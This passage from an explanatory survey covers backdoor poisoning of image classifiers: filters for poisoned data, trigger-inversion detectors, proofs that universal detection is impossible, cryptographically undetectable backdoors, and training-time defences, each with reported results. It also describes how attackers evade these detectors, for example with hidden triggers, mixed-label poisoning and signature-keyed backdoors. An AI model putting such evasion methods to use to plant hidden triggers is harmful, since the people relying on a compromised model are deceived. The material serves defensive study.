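The 500 altered pictures made up 10% of the target class, about the same share as in the experiments where Tran and colleagues had removed nearly all the mislabelled poisons. The results likely differ because, during training, the altered pictures only have to push the model's parameters in a direction that helps the attacker. Their representations don't have to end up far from those of other cats.

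Spectral signatures may still have caught most of the 500 altered pictures. Judging by other tests of the same attack with 50 and 100 altered pictures, about 75 would produce the 37% success rate that remained after filtering. If the pictures that survived the filter were as effective as those in the other tests, the filter removed more than 400.

Activation clustering weakened the attack further, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points, which few owners would accept. The size of the loss suggests that the method discarded a lot of clean data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a related problem. On CIFAR-10 with no poison, activation clustering flagged clean pictures in only some runs, depending on the random seed. On a medical dataset, it flagged none of 4,708 clean pictures in any of five runs. The paper does not explain the difference.

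The 15% success rate may also overstate how much of the backdoor remained, because a model that misclassifies more than a quarter of clean pictures will sometimes mistake a dog for a cat even without a trigger.

### Outliers or ordinary features

Both filters treat poisoned samples as outliers, a small group that differs from the natural data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reject this view in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that a trigger is just another feature of the dataset, and that nothing in the data itself shows an attacker put it there.

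Khaddaj and colleagues support this with two demonstrations on ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on a picture from another class, so the hat worked as a trigger. But a genuine dataset could also contain cats in hats. In the second, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model predict "tennis ball". They cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to pictures from other classes makes models more likely to predict "deer".

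A detector that flags every pattern with this effect will also flag the tennis balls, but one that ignores them can miss the hats. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. The outlier methods assume that poisoned and clean samples are separated in the representation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker can try to violate any of these assumptions, and some existing attacks are designed to remove the separation that outlier methods need.

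*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on models that nobody had attacked. The researchers found natural triggers in these models and combined pictures containing them with clean pictures. The silhouette scores of the mixed sets overlapped with those of clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

These examples show that a planted trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural one, but not that most are. A black-and-white pattern in the corner of 500 bird photographs has no natural counterpart, and the outlier methods did well on marks of that kind. The argument also concerns only the dataset's contents, so someone checking records of origin could still find that one account uploaded all the cats in hats. This limit on screening datasets is separate from the limits that theorists have proved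 for detecting backdoored models.

The owner's goal also matters. A tennis-ball trigger is a weakness no matter who caused it, and someone worried about attacks on the finished model would want to know about it. But the pictures that teach the model this trigger are correctly labelled pictures of tennis balls, and the model needs them to learn to recognise tennis balls.

### Looking for the strongest feature

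Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any function that gives 1 for pictures that contain a certain pattern and 0 for the rest. The feature's support is the set of training pictures for which it gives 1. If 500 training pictures carry a red square, those 500 are the support of the red-square feature.

A feature is strong if one more example of it changes the model a lot. To measure this, the researchers use the margin, which is the model's score for a picture's given label minus its highest score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on pictures with the feature, for models whose training data included exactly k other pictures with it. The strength is the gain from adding one more:

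s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A few more pictures of a rare breed of dog quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. More pictures with grass in them make little difference, so grass is a weak one.

An attacker cannot easily violate this assumption without spoiling the attack. The trigger should have little effect on the model when the training data contains no poisoned pictures, so g(0) is low, and a strong effect when the data contains all of them, so g is high there and must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better backdoor, and that a detector would have no basis for singling out the weaker of the two. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it won't satisfy an owner who wants to remove the planted pictures in particular.

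To find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the dataset. For every picture i, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts its margin from the pictures a model was trained on:

margin on picture i ≈ Σ wᵢⱼ, summed over the pictures j in the training data

The weight wᵢⱼ estimates how much picture j helps a model to give picture i its label. Poisoned pictures all teach the same trigger, so they should help one another more than clean pictures help them. The method therefore looks for the set V of p pictures with the largest value of

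Σ over i in V of [ average wᵢⱼ for j in V − average wᵢⱼ for j outside V ]

Suppose each of ten poisoned pictures raises the margin on the others by 0.2, while a typical clean picture raises it by 0.01. The poisoned set scores 10 × (0.2 − 0.01) = 1.9. Ten clean pictures with nothing special in common would score about zero.

Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the poisoned pictures are the single best set if the trigger is strong enough. Let δ be its lead in strength over every other feature with the same number of supporting pictures, measured at the number of poisoned pictures that a random subset typically contains. The guarantee holds if

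δ > 2pC √e n^(1/4)

where n is the size of the dataset, e bounds the average squared error of the linear formulas, and C is a constant.

The proof assumes that the owner knows p and can find the best set. In practice p is unknown, and the search is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient way to solve it in general. The researchers therefore used a shortcut, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Their program starts from a random set and swaps pictures in and out until the total stops improving. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several guesses at p. Pictures that appear often in the resulting sets get high scores.

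They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by removing the 10% of pictures with the highest scores (20% in the second experiment) and retraining. The table gives accuracy on pictures with the trigger, so high accuracy means the backdoor no longer works. Without a defence, the models were 86% to 87% accurate on clean pictures.

| Experiment | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
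|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.90% | 19.68% | 30.99% | 85.06% |
| 2. False labels, 5% | 12.92% | 12.93% | 13.63% | 83.13% |
| 3. False labels, 1.5% | 49.57% | 48.85% | 78.22% | 84.11% |
| 4. False labels, 5% | 10.67% | 10.82% | 13.33% | 83.72% |
| 5. Turner and colleagues' hard samples, 1.5% | 75.58% | 82.83% | 85.41% | 83.72% |
| 6. The same, 5% | 41.89% | 51.05% | 85.60% | 84.79% |
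| 7. Trigger stamped on unaltered pictures, true labels, 5% | 71.68% | 73.28% | 82.70% | 84.02% |
| 8. The same, 10% | 52.08% | 56.78% | 71.93% | 84.66% |

The new method undid the attack in all eight experiments but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Spectral signatures did well on the hard samples with true labels and badly on three of the four attacks with false labels, the reverse of what its original reasoning suggests. Khaddaj and colleagues used their own implementation of spectral signatures, so the result may partly reflect details such as how many pictures it removed. Still, correct labels alone don't hide poisoned samples from an outlier method.

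Another defence in the same comparison, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did better than the new method on triggered pictures in the first six experiments and lost less clean accuracy in all eight. It assumes that poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, but a clean-label attack can violate that assumption. In the eighth experiment, the defence reached only 71.27% on triggered pictures.

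The strongest-feature assumption failed once, in the second experiment. The dataset contained so many poisoned pictures that a model trained on a random half of it already learned the trigger completely. One more poisoned picture then made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strength ranked a poisoned picture above a clean one only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers trained the models on 30% of the data instead of half, this rose to 99%. But they found the problem because they knew which pictures they had poisoned. An owner wouldn't know this and would have to try several subset sizes.

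That would multiply the amount of computation, which is already more than most owners can manage. A research group with a computing cluster can train 100,000 small models on CIFAR-10, but few could do the same for a dataset the size of ImageNet. The experiments also leave out hidden triggers, which don't fit the definitions well. If no training picture contains the patch, the feature that detects the patch has no support, though the faint perturbations might count as a strong feature of their own.

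### When only a few pictures are poisoned

Published poisoning rates usually refer to the whole dataset, but filters that work class by class depend on the poisoned share of the target class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* gives a formula for this share when an attack adds mislabelled pictures. If the target class made up a share c of the dataset before the attack and the poisons amount to a share p, the poisoned share of the class is p/(c + p). For a clean-label attack that alters pictures already in the class, it is p/c.

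The poisoned share of the target class can be much larger than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. *NARCISSUS* altered 0.05% of the pictures in each dataset. These made up 0.5% of the target class in CIFAR-10 but 10% in Tiny-ImageNet, which has twenty times as many classes.

Both of the older filters need a wider gap between poisoned and clean samples as the poisoned share of the class shrinks. Tran and colleagues' condition is met when the gap is at least σ√(6/q), which is 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 35σ when 0.5% is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may succeed with a smaller gap.

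A similar calculation applies to k-means, which chooses the split that removes the most variance. Splitting off a share q of the samples at a distance d from the rest removes q(1 − q)d². If the class follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ along its most variable direction, cutting it in half there removes about 0.64σ². The poisoned samples therefore get their own cluster only if d is more than about 2.7σ when they make up 10% of the class, or 11σ when they make up 0.5%. Otherwise k-means divides the clean pictures by some natural difference, such as light and dark backgrounds.

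Faint triggers make screening even harder because the gap they produce between poisoned and benign samples tends to be small to begin with. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the two separate poorly in the representation when the trigger is subtle. In *Checkerboard*, Yang and colleagues report that their faint clean-label pattern left no clear spectral signature.

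### Detectors that use a few verified pictures

Newer methods do better by using some pictures whose status the owner already knows. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 trusted pictures from each class. It trains a classifier on the suspect data, then approximates each picture's representation as closely as possible with a weighted average of the trusted representations from the same class. Subtracting this approximation removes much of the natural variation, such as a cat's pose or background, and leaves a residual.

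A large residual doesn't prove that a picture is poisoned, since 30 pictures can't cover every kind of cat. SCR therefore looks for a shift shared by many residuals in a class, and singles out a class if its shift is much stronger than other classes' shifts. Within that class, it flags the pictures whose residuals extend furthest along the shift, using a threshold set from the trusted pictures.

The researchers compared SCR with eight other detectors. The table shows the share of poisoned pictures that five of the methods found in four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and in this test it had the advantage of being given the target class and the number of poisons. Confusion training deliberately mislabels clean pictures so that a model can fit little except the backdoor. PSBD (2025) measures how predictions shift when parts of the network are switched off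 at random, and FLARE (2025) combines activations from several layers.

| Attack (poisoned share of the target class) | SPECTRE | Confusion training | PSBD | FLARE | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues' hard samples (10%) | 100% | 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
| SIG, a faint wave pattern (10%) | 99.8% | 99.4% | 2.6% | 97.0% | 100% |
| BAAT, a changed visual attribute (10%) | 97.0% | 100% | 0.2% | 0% | 100% |
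| COMBAT, a trigger made by a trained generator (50%) | 37.5% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 0.2% | 99.96% |

Several detectors can find correctly labelled poisons under these conditions, but a method that catches every sample from one attack may miss another attack entirely. Confusion training did well on all four but found none of the BAAT samples in Tiny-ImageNet, while SCR found all of them. After the researchers removed the samples SCR flagged and retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1% on each of three datasets. SCR flagged nothing on clean datasets.

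SCR's false alarms fall on one class, so they remove a much larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. In the BAAT test on CIFAR-10, SCR flagged 2.44% of all clean pictures, or about 1,200. All of these were in the target class, which lost more than a quarter of its 4,500 clean pictures. On average across the CIFAR-10 attacks, accuracy on the target class after retraining was 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned pictures.

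At thirty trusted pictures per class, the owner has to be sure of 300 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The method also assumes a single target class. Most importantly, the clean-label attacks in this comparison all poisoned at least 10% of the target class and put the trigger in the training pictures. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works against *NARCISSUS* with 25 pictures, or against hidden triggers. They also come from a single preprint by the method's inventors.

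Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from the observation that anyone who inspects pictures carefully enough to certify some as clean will probably confirm a few as poisoned too. Most defences ignore these, although they show directly what the attacker's samples look like. SAGE uses both kinds. It doesn't train on the suspect data at all, but computes representations with a network trained on a separate dataset. It then estimates how likely a picture is to be poisoned by comparing it with the verified ones:

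estimate = Σ over verified poisons of exp(τ · similarity) / Σ over all verified pictures of exp(τ · similarity)

The scale τ, learned in advance, controls how much more the closest matches count. Suppose τ = 10 and a picture has a similarity of 0.8 to one verified poison and 0.5 to each of ten verified clean pictures. The poison contributes e⁸, or about 2,981, and the clean pictures together contribute 10 × e⁵, or about 1,484, so the estimate is 67%.

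Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-label attacks. Three were targeted attacks without a trigger. In every test of these on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures while discarding less than 2% of the data. The other four were backdoor attacks, including *NARCISSUS*. For these, the researchers make the weaker claim that SAGE was the only defence to suppress the attacks effectively without discarding too much data. The one rival that pushed attack success significantly lower discarded so many pictures that the retrained model's accuracy fell below 50%.

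SAGE needs confirmed poisons to start from, so an owner who only suspects poisoning can't use it. It suits an owner who has already caught some poisons, for example by tracing a model's errors to one contributor's uploads, and has to find the rest. Han and colleagues found that even a handful of confirmed poisons helped substantially, and that spreading the verified clean pictures across the classes mattered more than having many of them.

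## Testing a trained model for a trigger, and what a clean result proves

The screening methods described so far need the training data. Someone who buys or downloads a finished model rarely has that data, and an owner who screened it may have missed some poisoned samples. Both can still examine the trained model. Accuracy on clean inputs won't reveal a backdoor, so the examiner has to look for the trigger without knowing what it looks like.

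### Searching for a pattern that reaches a class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this search into an optimisation problem, an approach now called trigger inversion. The examiner needs the model and some clean, correctly labelled pictures. A candidate trigger has two parts: a pattern of colours, p, and a mask, m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Adding the candidate to a picture x gives

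T(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel completely, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For each class t, the program looks for

arg min over m and p of [ Σ L(T(x), t, θ) + λ Σ mᵢ ]

The first sum runs over the clean pictures and is small when the candidate makes the model put them in class t. The second sum adds the mask values over all pixels, so it measures the candidate's size. The weight λ controls how heavily size counts, and the program adjusts it so that the candidate still moves more than 99% of the pictures into class t. The model's parameters θ stay fixed.

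This is a search for a universal adversarial perturbation towards class t, with a penalty on size instead of a fixed bound. Normal models have such perturbations too, so finding one is not evidence of an attack. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) ran the search on a CIFAR-10 model and found a pattern that looked like an airplane and made the model classify images as "airplane", although nobody had planted it.

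The examiner therefore compares the classes to see whether one is unusually easy to reach. In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger sends pictures to the target class, so the smallest pattern that does this can't be larger than the trigger. If the trigger is a patch of 16 pixels, the target class needs a mask of at most about 16 pixels, while other classes may need one several times larger.

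### The outlier score

To decide what counts as unusual, Wang and colleagues compare each class's pattern with the median size:

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The factor of 1.4826 puts the denominator on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A class counts as backdoored if its pattern is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

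Suppose a model has ten classes. Nine need patterns of size 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 65, 66 and 70, and the tenth needs only 20. The median is 61.5. The distances from it have a median of 3, which becomes 4.45 after scaling. The tenth class scores

(61.5 − 20) / 4.45 ≈ 9.3

and the examiner flags it. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation it would score less than 3, because the one extreme value inflates the standard deviation.

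Now suppose the attacker used a trigger spread over the whole picture, and the smallest pattern for the target class has size 57. The median and the scaled deviation are unchanged, but the class scores (61.5 − 57) / 4.45 ≈ 1.0 and passes. Any size above about 52.6 would pass.

A faint trigger can be large by this measure. A mid-grey pixel (value 128) is at most 128 levels away from any replacement colour, so shifting it by 16 levels takes a mask value of at least 16/128 = 0.125. Doing this to all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture gives a mask of size 128, while an opaque three-by-three patch has a size of 9. The search may still find a smaller trigger for the same backdoor, but the size of the planted trigger no longer guarantees that the target class will stand out.

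### Results on visible patches, and false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the picture. The attacker had put it on falsely labelled samples that made up 10% to 20% of the training data. In the other two, an earlier attack had tied a trigger covering 7% of the picture to particular neurons. All six models scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2.

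The recovered pattern doesn't have to match the trigger. For the white squares, it appeared in the right place but was smaller. In one face-recognition model, a patch of 576 pixels was recovered as a pattern of size 171. For the other two models, the pattern appeared elsewhere in the picture and was between a sixth and an eleventh of the trigger's size. Any small pattern that moves images into the class is enough for detection, but it may mislead an examiner who wants to know what to look for on a camera feed.

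The cut-off also produces false alarms. If the sizes for clean classes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. A clean model with ten classes then has roughly a one-in-five chance of having at least one class flagged. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 23 classes, compared with the 29 or so that the bell curve predicts. They argue that these flags are useful warnings because the flagged classes are easier to reach than the rest, but the flags don't show that an attacker was involved.

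The search has to run once for every class. For the 1,283 people, this took 5.2 hours on a single graphics processor of the time, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped most searches early and finished only the promising ones.

### A small patch that the search misses

Another weakness of trigger inversion, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* points out, is that it assumes the trigger works on pictures from any class. A trigger that only makes the model label dogs as cats fits the search poorly, because the search looks for a pattern that also makes the model label ships and trucks as cats. Wang and colleagues recognised that an attacker might restrict the trigger in this way to avoid detection.

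Souri and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models backdoored with their hidden-trigger attack, and the backdoored class did not score above 2 in any experiment. The likely reasons are that the attack was built for a single source class and that its trigger works about 85% of the time, while Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that moves more than 99% of the pictures into the target class. The trigger's size can't explain the result, since it was a small, colourful patch. Its absence from the training data can't explain the result directly either, because Neural Cleanse examines only the model.

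Souri and colleagues also tried STRIP (2019), which checks inputs while the model is in use. STRIP blends each incoming picture with several other pictures and looks at how the model classifies the blends. An ordinary photograph of a dog, blended with a ship, a frog and a truck, should get a variety of answers. A strong trigger should keep producing the target class whatever lies underneath. STRIP measures the variety by the entropy of the predictions,

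H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. If the model is certain of "cat" every time, H is 0, and if it spreads its answers evenly over ten classes, H is about 3.3. STRIP rejects an input whose entropy is below a threshold.

STRIP lowered the attack's success rate from 85.27% to 62.68%, so it stopped only about a quarter of the triggered pictures that would otherwise have worked. Clean accuracy hardly changed. STRIP's blending fades the patch and covers the dog with other objects, so if the backdoor needs both, the model's answers will vary as they do for a clean picture.

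An examiner can look for single-source triggers by searching each pair of source and target classes separately. A model with ten classes then needs 90 searches instead of 10, and one with a thousand classes needs 999,000.

### Discounting what every model has

Two later methods try to filter out patterns that would also fool a normal model. Lukas and Kerschbaum use a small set of trusted pictures to make a repaired copy of the suspect model. They then search for a pattern that makes the suspect model put pictures in class t while the repaired copy still classifies them correctly. The two models are otherwise very similar, so a natural weakness should appear in both, and a pattern that fools only the suspect model is more likely to come from an attacker. The method depends on the repair having removed the backdoor.

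A search for a trigger can push inputs into any class, in a clean or a backdoored model, by adding features that belong to that class, such as wings for airplanes. The trigger offers a second way into a backdoor's target class, but a clean class with very distinctive features may look just as suspicious. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) proposes making the search avoid each class's own features, so that only other routes, such as the trigger, remain.

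A linear classifier shows how this works. It scores an input x for class k as wₖ · x, where wₖ is a vector of weights. Suppose the first number in each vector below belongs to the class's own natural feature and the second to the trigger:

clean class: w = (8, 0)
target class: w = (6, 3)

Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is 8 for the clean class and √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7 for the target class, so an examiner looking for the highest score would suspect the wrong class. If the examiner searches only inputs at right angles to the natural feature, the highest scores become 0 for the clean class and 3 for the target class, so the examiner would suspect the right one.

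Yang and colleagues prove the general version for classifiers whose weights are sums of training samples, as they are in some standard methods. A clean class's weights come only from its own pictures, so an input at right angles to all of those pictures scores zero for that class. The target class's weights also include poisoned samples, and some of their contribution to the score remains. The proof relies on the poisoned samples coming from another class, so it assumes they are falsely labeled.

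In a deep network, the researchers apply the idea to representations. For each class, they use a few clean pictures to learn a mask v that picks out the activations the model relies on to recognise that class. They then add a penalty to the search:

penalty = average over clean pictures x of class t of max(0, cos( R(T), v · R(x) ))

Here R(x) is the representation of x, R(T) is that of the candidate triggered input, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A candidate that resembles the class's own features receives a high penalty. The examiner can add this term to existing detectors, though this usually requires ten clean pictures per class.

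### Gains on mixed-label attacks

The researchers tested their method partly on a new attack they designed to be hard to detect. When an attacker adds a trigger to images of dogs and labels them as cats, the model often learns to classify other things with the trigger, such as ships, as cats too. The new attack also adds the trigger to some ships and trucks but leaves their labels correct, which teaches the model that the trigger matters only on dogs. Yang and colleagues call this a mixed-label attack. Although some of its poisoned samples have correct labels, it isn't a clean-label attack, because the mislabeled dogs create the backdoor.

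They added the penalty to three detectors. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on pictures from every class. PT-RED looks for the smallest perturbation that moves pictures from one class to another. MMBD looks for an input that raises one class's score as far above the others as possible, and normally uses no clean pictures. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 before and after adding the penalty. A detection counts only if the detector also identifies the right target class.

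| | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MMBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models correctly passed | 72% → 70% | 62% → 72% | 86% → 96% |
| Mixed-label, small patch | 48% → 66% | 12% → 16% | 40% → 70% |
| Mixed-label, chessboard pattern | 42% → 54% | 90% → 100% | 0% → 66% |
| Mixed-label, one pixel | 10% → 38% | 84% → 92% | 20% → 94% |
| Mixed-label, blended image | 48% → 74% | 78% → 90% | 12% → 78% |

The penalty helped in every mixed-label test, and it helped most with MMBD. The results on the one-pixel trigger also support the explanation for the missed hidden trigger. Without the penalty, PT-RED, which searches pair by pair, found 84% of the one-pixel backdoors, while Neural Cleanse, which looks for one pattern for all classes, found 10%. But PT-RED did badly on the small patch, because it looks for a change added to the existing pixels and a patch replaces them.

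Each percentage comes from only ten models, which the researchers ran through each detector five times, so small differences mean little. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 28% of the clean models, consistent with the one-in-five rate estimated above.

Detection was uneven for Turner and colleagues' attack, which uses correctly labelled samples. When 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, which is half of the target class, the penalty raised MMBD's detection rate from 30% to 76% but Neural Cleanse's only from 0% to 4%. On a dataset of German traffic signs, MMBD found the same kind of backdoor every time, with or without the penalty. None of the study's thirteen attacks used a hidden trigger like that of Souri and colleagues.

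The method could also fail if the trigger resembles the target class, as the trigger in *NARCISSUS* does, because the search would then avoid the trigger too. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this by using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". MMBD with the penalty still found the backdoor in at least 90% of trials. But by the researchers' measure, the strongest of these triggers resembled real dogs slightly less than the dogs resembled one another. An attacker who optimised the trigger might get closer.

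### How much a clean result lowers the risk

The value of a clean result depends on how often the test finds the attack in question. Suppose one model in a hundred has a one-pixel, mixed-label backdoor, and take MMBD's rates from the table, counting a wrongly named target class as a miss. With the penalty, the test misses 6% of the backdoored models and passes 96% of the clean ones. The chance that a model that passes is backdoored is

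(0.01 × 0.06) / (0.01 × 0.06 + 0.99 × 0.96) ≈ 0.06%

so a clean result reduces the risk about sixteenfold. Without the penalty, the test misses 80% of the backdoored models and passes 86% of the clean ones, and the same calculation gives 0.93%. The examiner has learned almost nothing.

The calculation requires both rates, but Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observed in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models and don't report false alarms. One detector in Yang and colleagues' comparison, BTI-DBF, originally flagged every clean model tested.

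Detection rates also depend on how much data the attacker poisoned. UNICORN, another trigger inversion method, had a published detection rate of 95% for a patch trigger when 5% of the training data was poisoned. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.1%, still enough for the backdoor to work, its detection rate was 54%.

In experiments by Lukas and Kerschbaum, backdoors planted with fewer poisoned samples were harder to detect but easier to remove by repairing the model. An examiner might therefore repair a model even if it passes the test, in case it has a backdoor too weak to notice. Using 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data as trusted pictures, their defences worked against all six attacks they tried and lowered accuracy by at most two points.

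### Why no detector works against every attack

Pichler and colleagues asked whether a better detector could show conclusively whether a model's training data had been poisoned. In their setup, clean samples come from a probability distribution P₀ and poisoned samples from another, P_b. An attacker either leaves the training set alone or replaces a share γ of its N samples with draws from P_b. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean samples, and must determine which case occurred. Because the two cases are equally likely, guessing gives an error rate of ½.

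A universal detector would have to keep its error below some level α for every pair of distributions, with no information about which pair applies. No detector could do this if P₀ and P_b were nearly the same. The total variation distance measures how different they are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Pichler and colleagues require it to be at least 1 − β, where β is small. They also give the detector the training set and the exact P₀. If no detector can succeed with this information, none can succeed with only the model.

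They prove that it does fail. If a sample can take infinitely many values, then for any detector there is a pair of distributions on which it does no better than guessing. If a sample can take |X| values, an error rate of α requires a training set of at least roughly

N ≈ √( β |X| ln(1/2α) )

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Let P₀ be uniform over all |X| values, and let P_b be uniform over a secret, randomly chosen share β of them. Until some value occurs twice, draws from the secret subset look exactly like draws from the whole set. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only after about √(β|X|) draws. There are 256^3,072 possible CIFAR-10 images. With β = 0.001 and an allowed error of 10%, the detector would need more than 10^3,697 training samples.

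The detector fails because it lacks information about the attack. If it were given P_b as well as P₀, then with 50,000 samples, 1% of them poisoned, it could count the samples that are likely under P_b but unlikely under P₀, and it would almost always be right.

The proof covers every possible pair of distributions, including many unlike photographs and many in which the altered samples would not plant a working backdoor. Real attackers have far fewer options. Pichler and colleagues say that detectors can still work in specific scenarios. Like Khaddaj and colleagues, they conclude that a defence has to assume something about the attack or the data. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes a small trigger that works on every class.

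They also give a small example in which the backdoor does work. A detector checks whether the data look normal along one direction in a plane. An attacker who knows the direction shifts the poisoned samples so that nothing changes along it, and gives them false labels. With half of the 150 samples poisoned, the classifier's decision boundary moved, but the detector's test returned a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise an alarm. The attacker could evade the test because the defender had to choose it first.

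### Undetectable backdoors, and who can plant them

A stronger result concerns attackers who train the model themselves. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model approves the loan. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly.

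Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, the cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. The altered model behaves differently only when the input contains a valid signature. An examiner who can submit inputs but can't look inside the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A search like trigger inversion would therefore fail.

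The second construction hides the backdoor even from an examiner who can read every weight, but the proof covers only certain simple networks built from random features. In the main version, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Screening the dataset would find nothing, because the dataset is clean. Finding the backdoor in the weights would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

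Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend this kind of guarantee to deep image classifiers used in practice. Their attacker makes a small structured change to some of a trained model's weights and hides it under random noise. The researchers prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from the same model with only the noise added is at least as hard as a statistical problem widely believed to be intractable. In tests on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded more than 93% of the time. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors did little better than guessing across the study's three datasets.

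The guarantee compares the backdoored model with a noisy one, not with the original. Someone with a trusted copy of the original weights, or just their hash, would see at once that the file had changed. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points, which a buyer might notice if the original's accuracy is public.

Both results require control over the training process or the weights, so neither applies to an attacker who can only alter training samples. Lukas and Kerschbaum explain that a data poisoner influences what the model learns but can't control how the parameters encode it. When they gave an attacker control of training, the attacker could confine the backdoor to a small, random subset of the parameters, and the backdoor was harder to detect and remove than those planted by poisoning.

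Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could produce a backdoor that someone who can read the weights couldn't detect, and they cite the success of spectral methods against poisoning. Their doubt is reasonable but unproven, and those methods worked less well against hidden triggers and some faint ones.

An examiner should therefore find out who trained the model before deciding how much to rely on a test. An owner who trained the model with trusted code on trusted machines has to worry only about the data, and a good detector can provide real evidence about that threat. A buyer of a finished model can't rule out a backdoor by testing. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could instead supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the seller ran the agreed algorithm. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the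 training, and it doesn't help a buyer who also depends on the seller to choose the algorithm.

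## Training so that the trigger is not learned

An owner who has screened a dataset can rarely be sure that it is clean, and a test of the finished model can miss a backdoor. The owner can also train in a way that keeps poisoned samples from planting a backdoor, or repair the model afterwards. Most of these methods lower accuracy on clean inputs. In 2021, Souri and colleagues tested several of them on CIFAR-10 against their own hidden-trigger attack, with changes of up to 16/255, and measured how much each method reduced the attack's success and the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

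| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.16% |
| Unlearning suspected samples (5 passes) | 70.72% | 87.53% |
| Blending training pictures together | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| Adversarial training | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Pruning neurons, lightly | 51.03% | 80.05% |
| Pruning neurons, more heavily | 27.87% | 71.75% |
| Differentially private training | 13.14% | 70.00% |

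None of these methods reduced the success rate below 50% while keeping clean accuracy above 72%. But several of them do much better or much worse against other attacks.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. It replaces the ordinary training loss with a worst-case one:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

At each step, the program searches for the small change δᵢ that most raises the loss on each picture. It then updates the parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed pictures, keeping their original labels. The model learns to give the same answer when a picture is changed within the bound. If poisoned samples work through faint perturbations, a model trained this way should learn little from those perturbations.

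*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that a backdoor planted by poisoning 5% of the training data succeeded every time after ordinary training and never after adversarial training. The adversarially trained model's error on its training data was 2% without the poison and 7% with it. This increase of 5 percentage points matches the poisoned share, as one would expect if the model never learned the attacker's labels.

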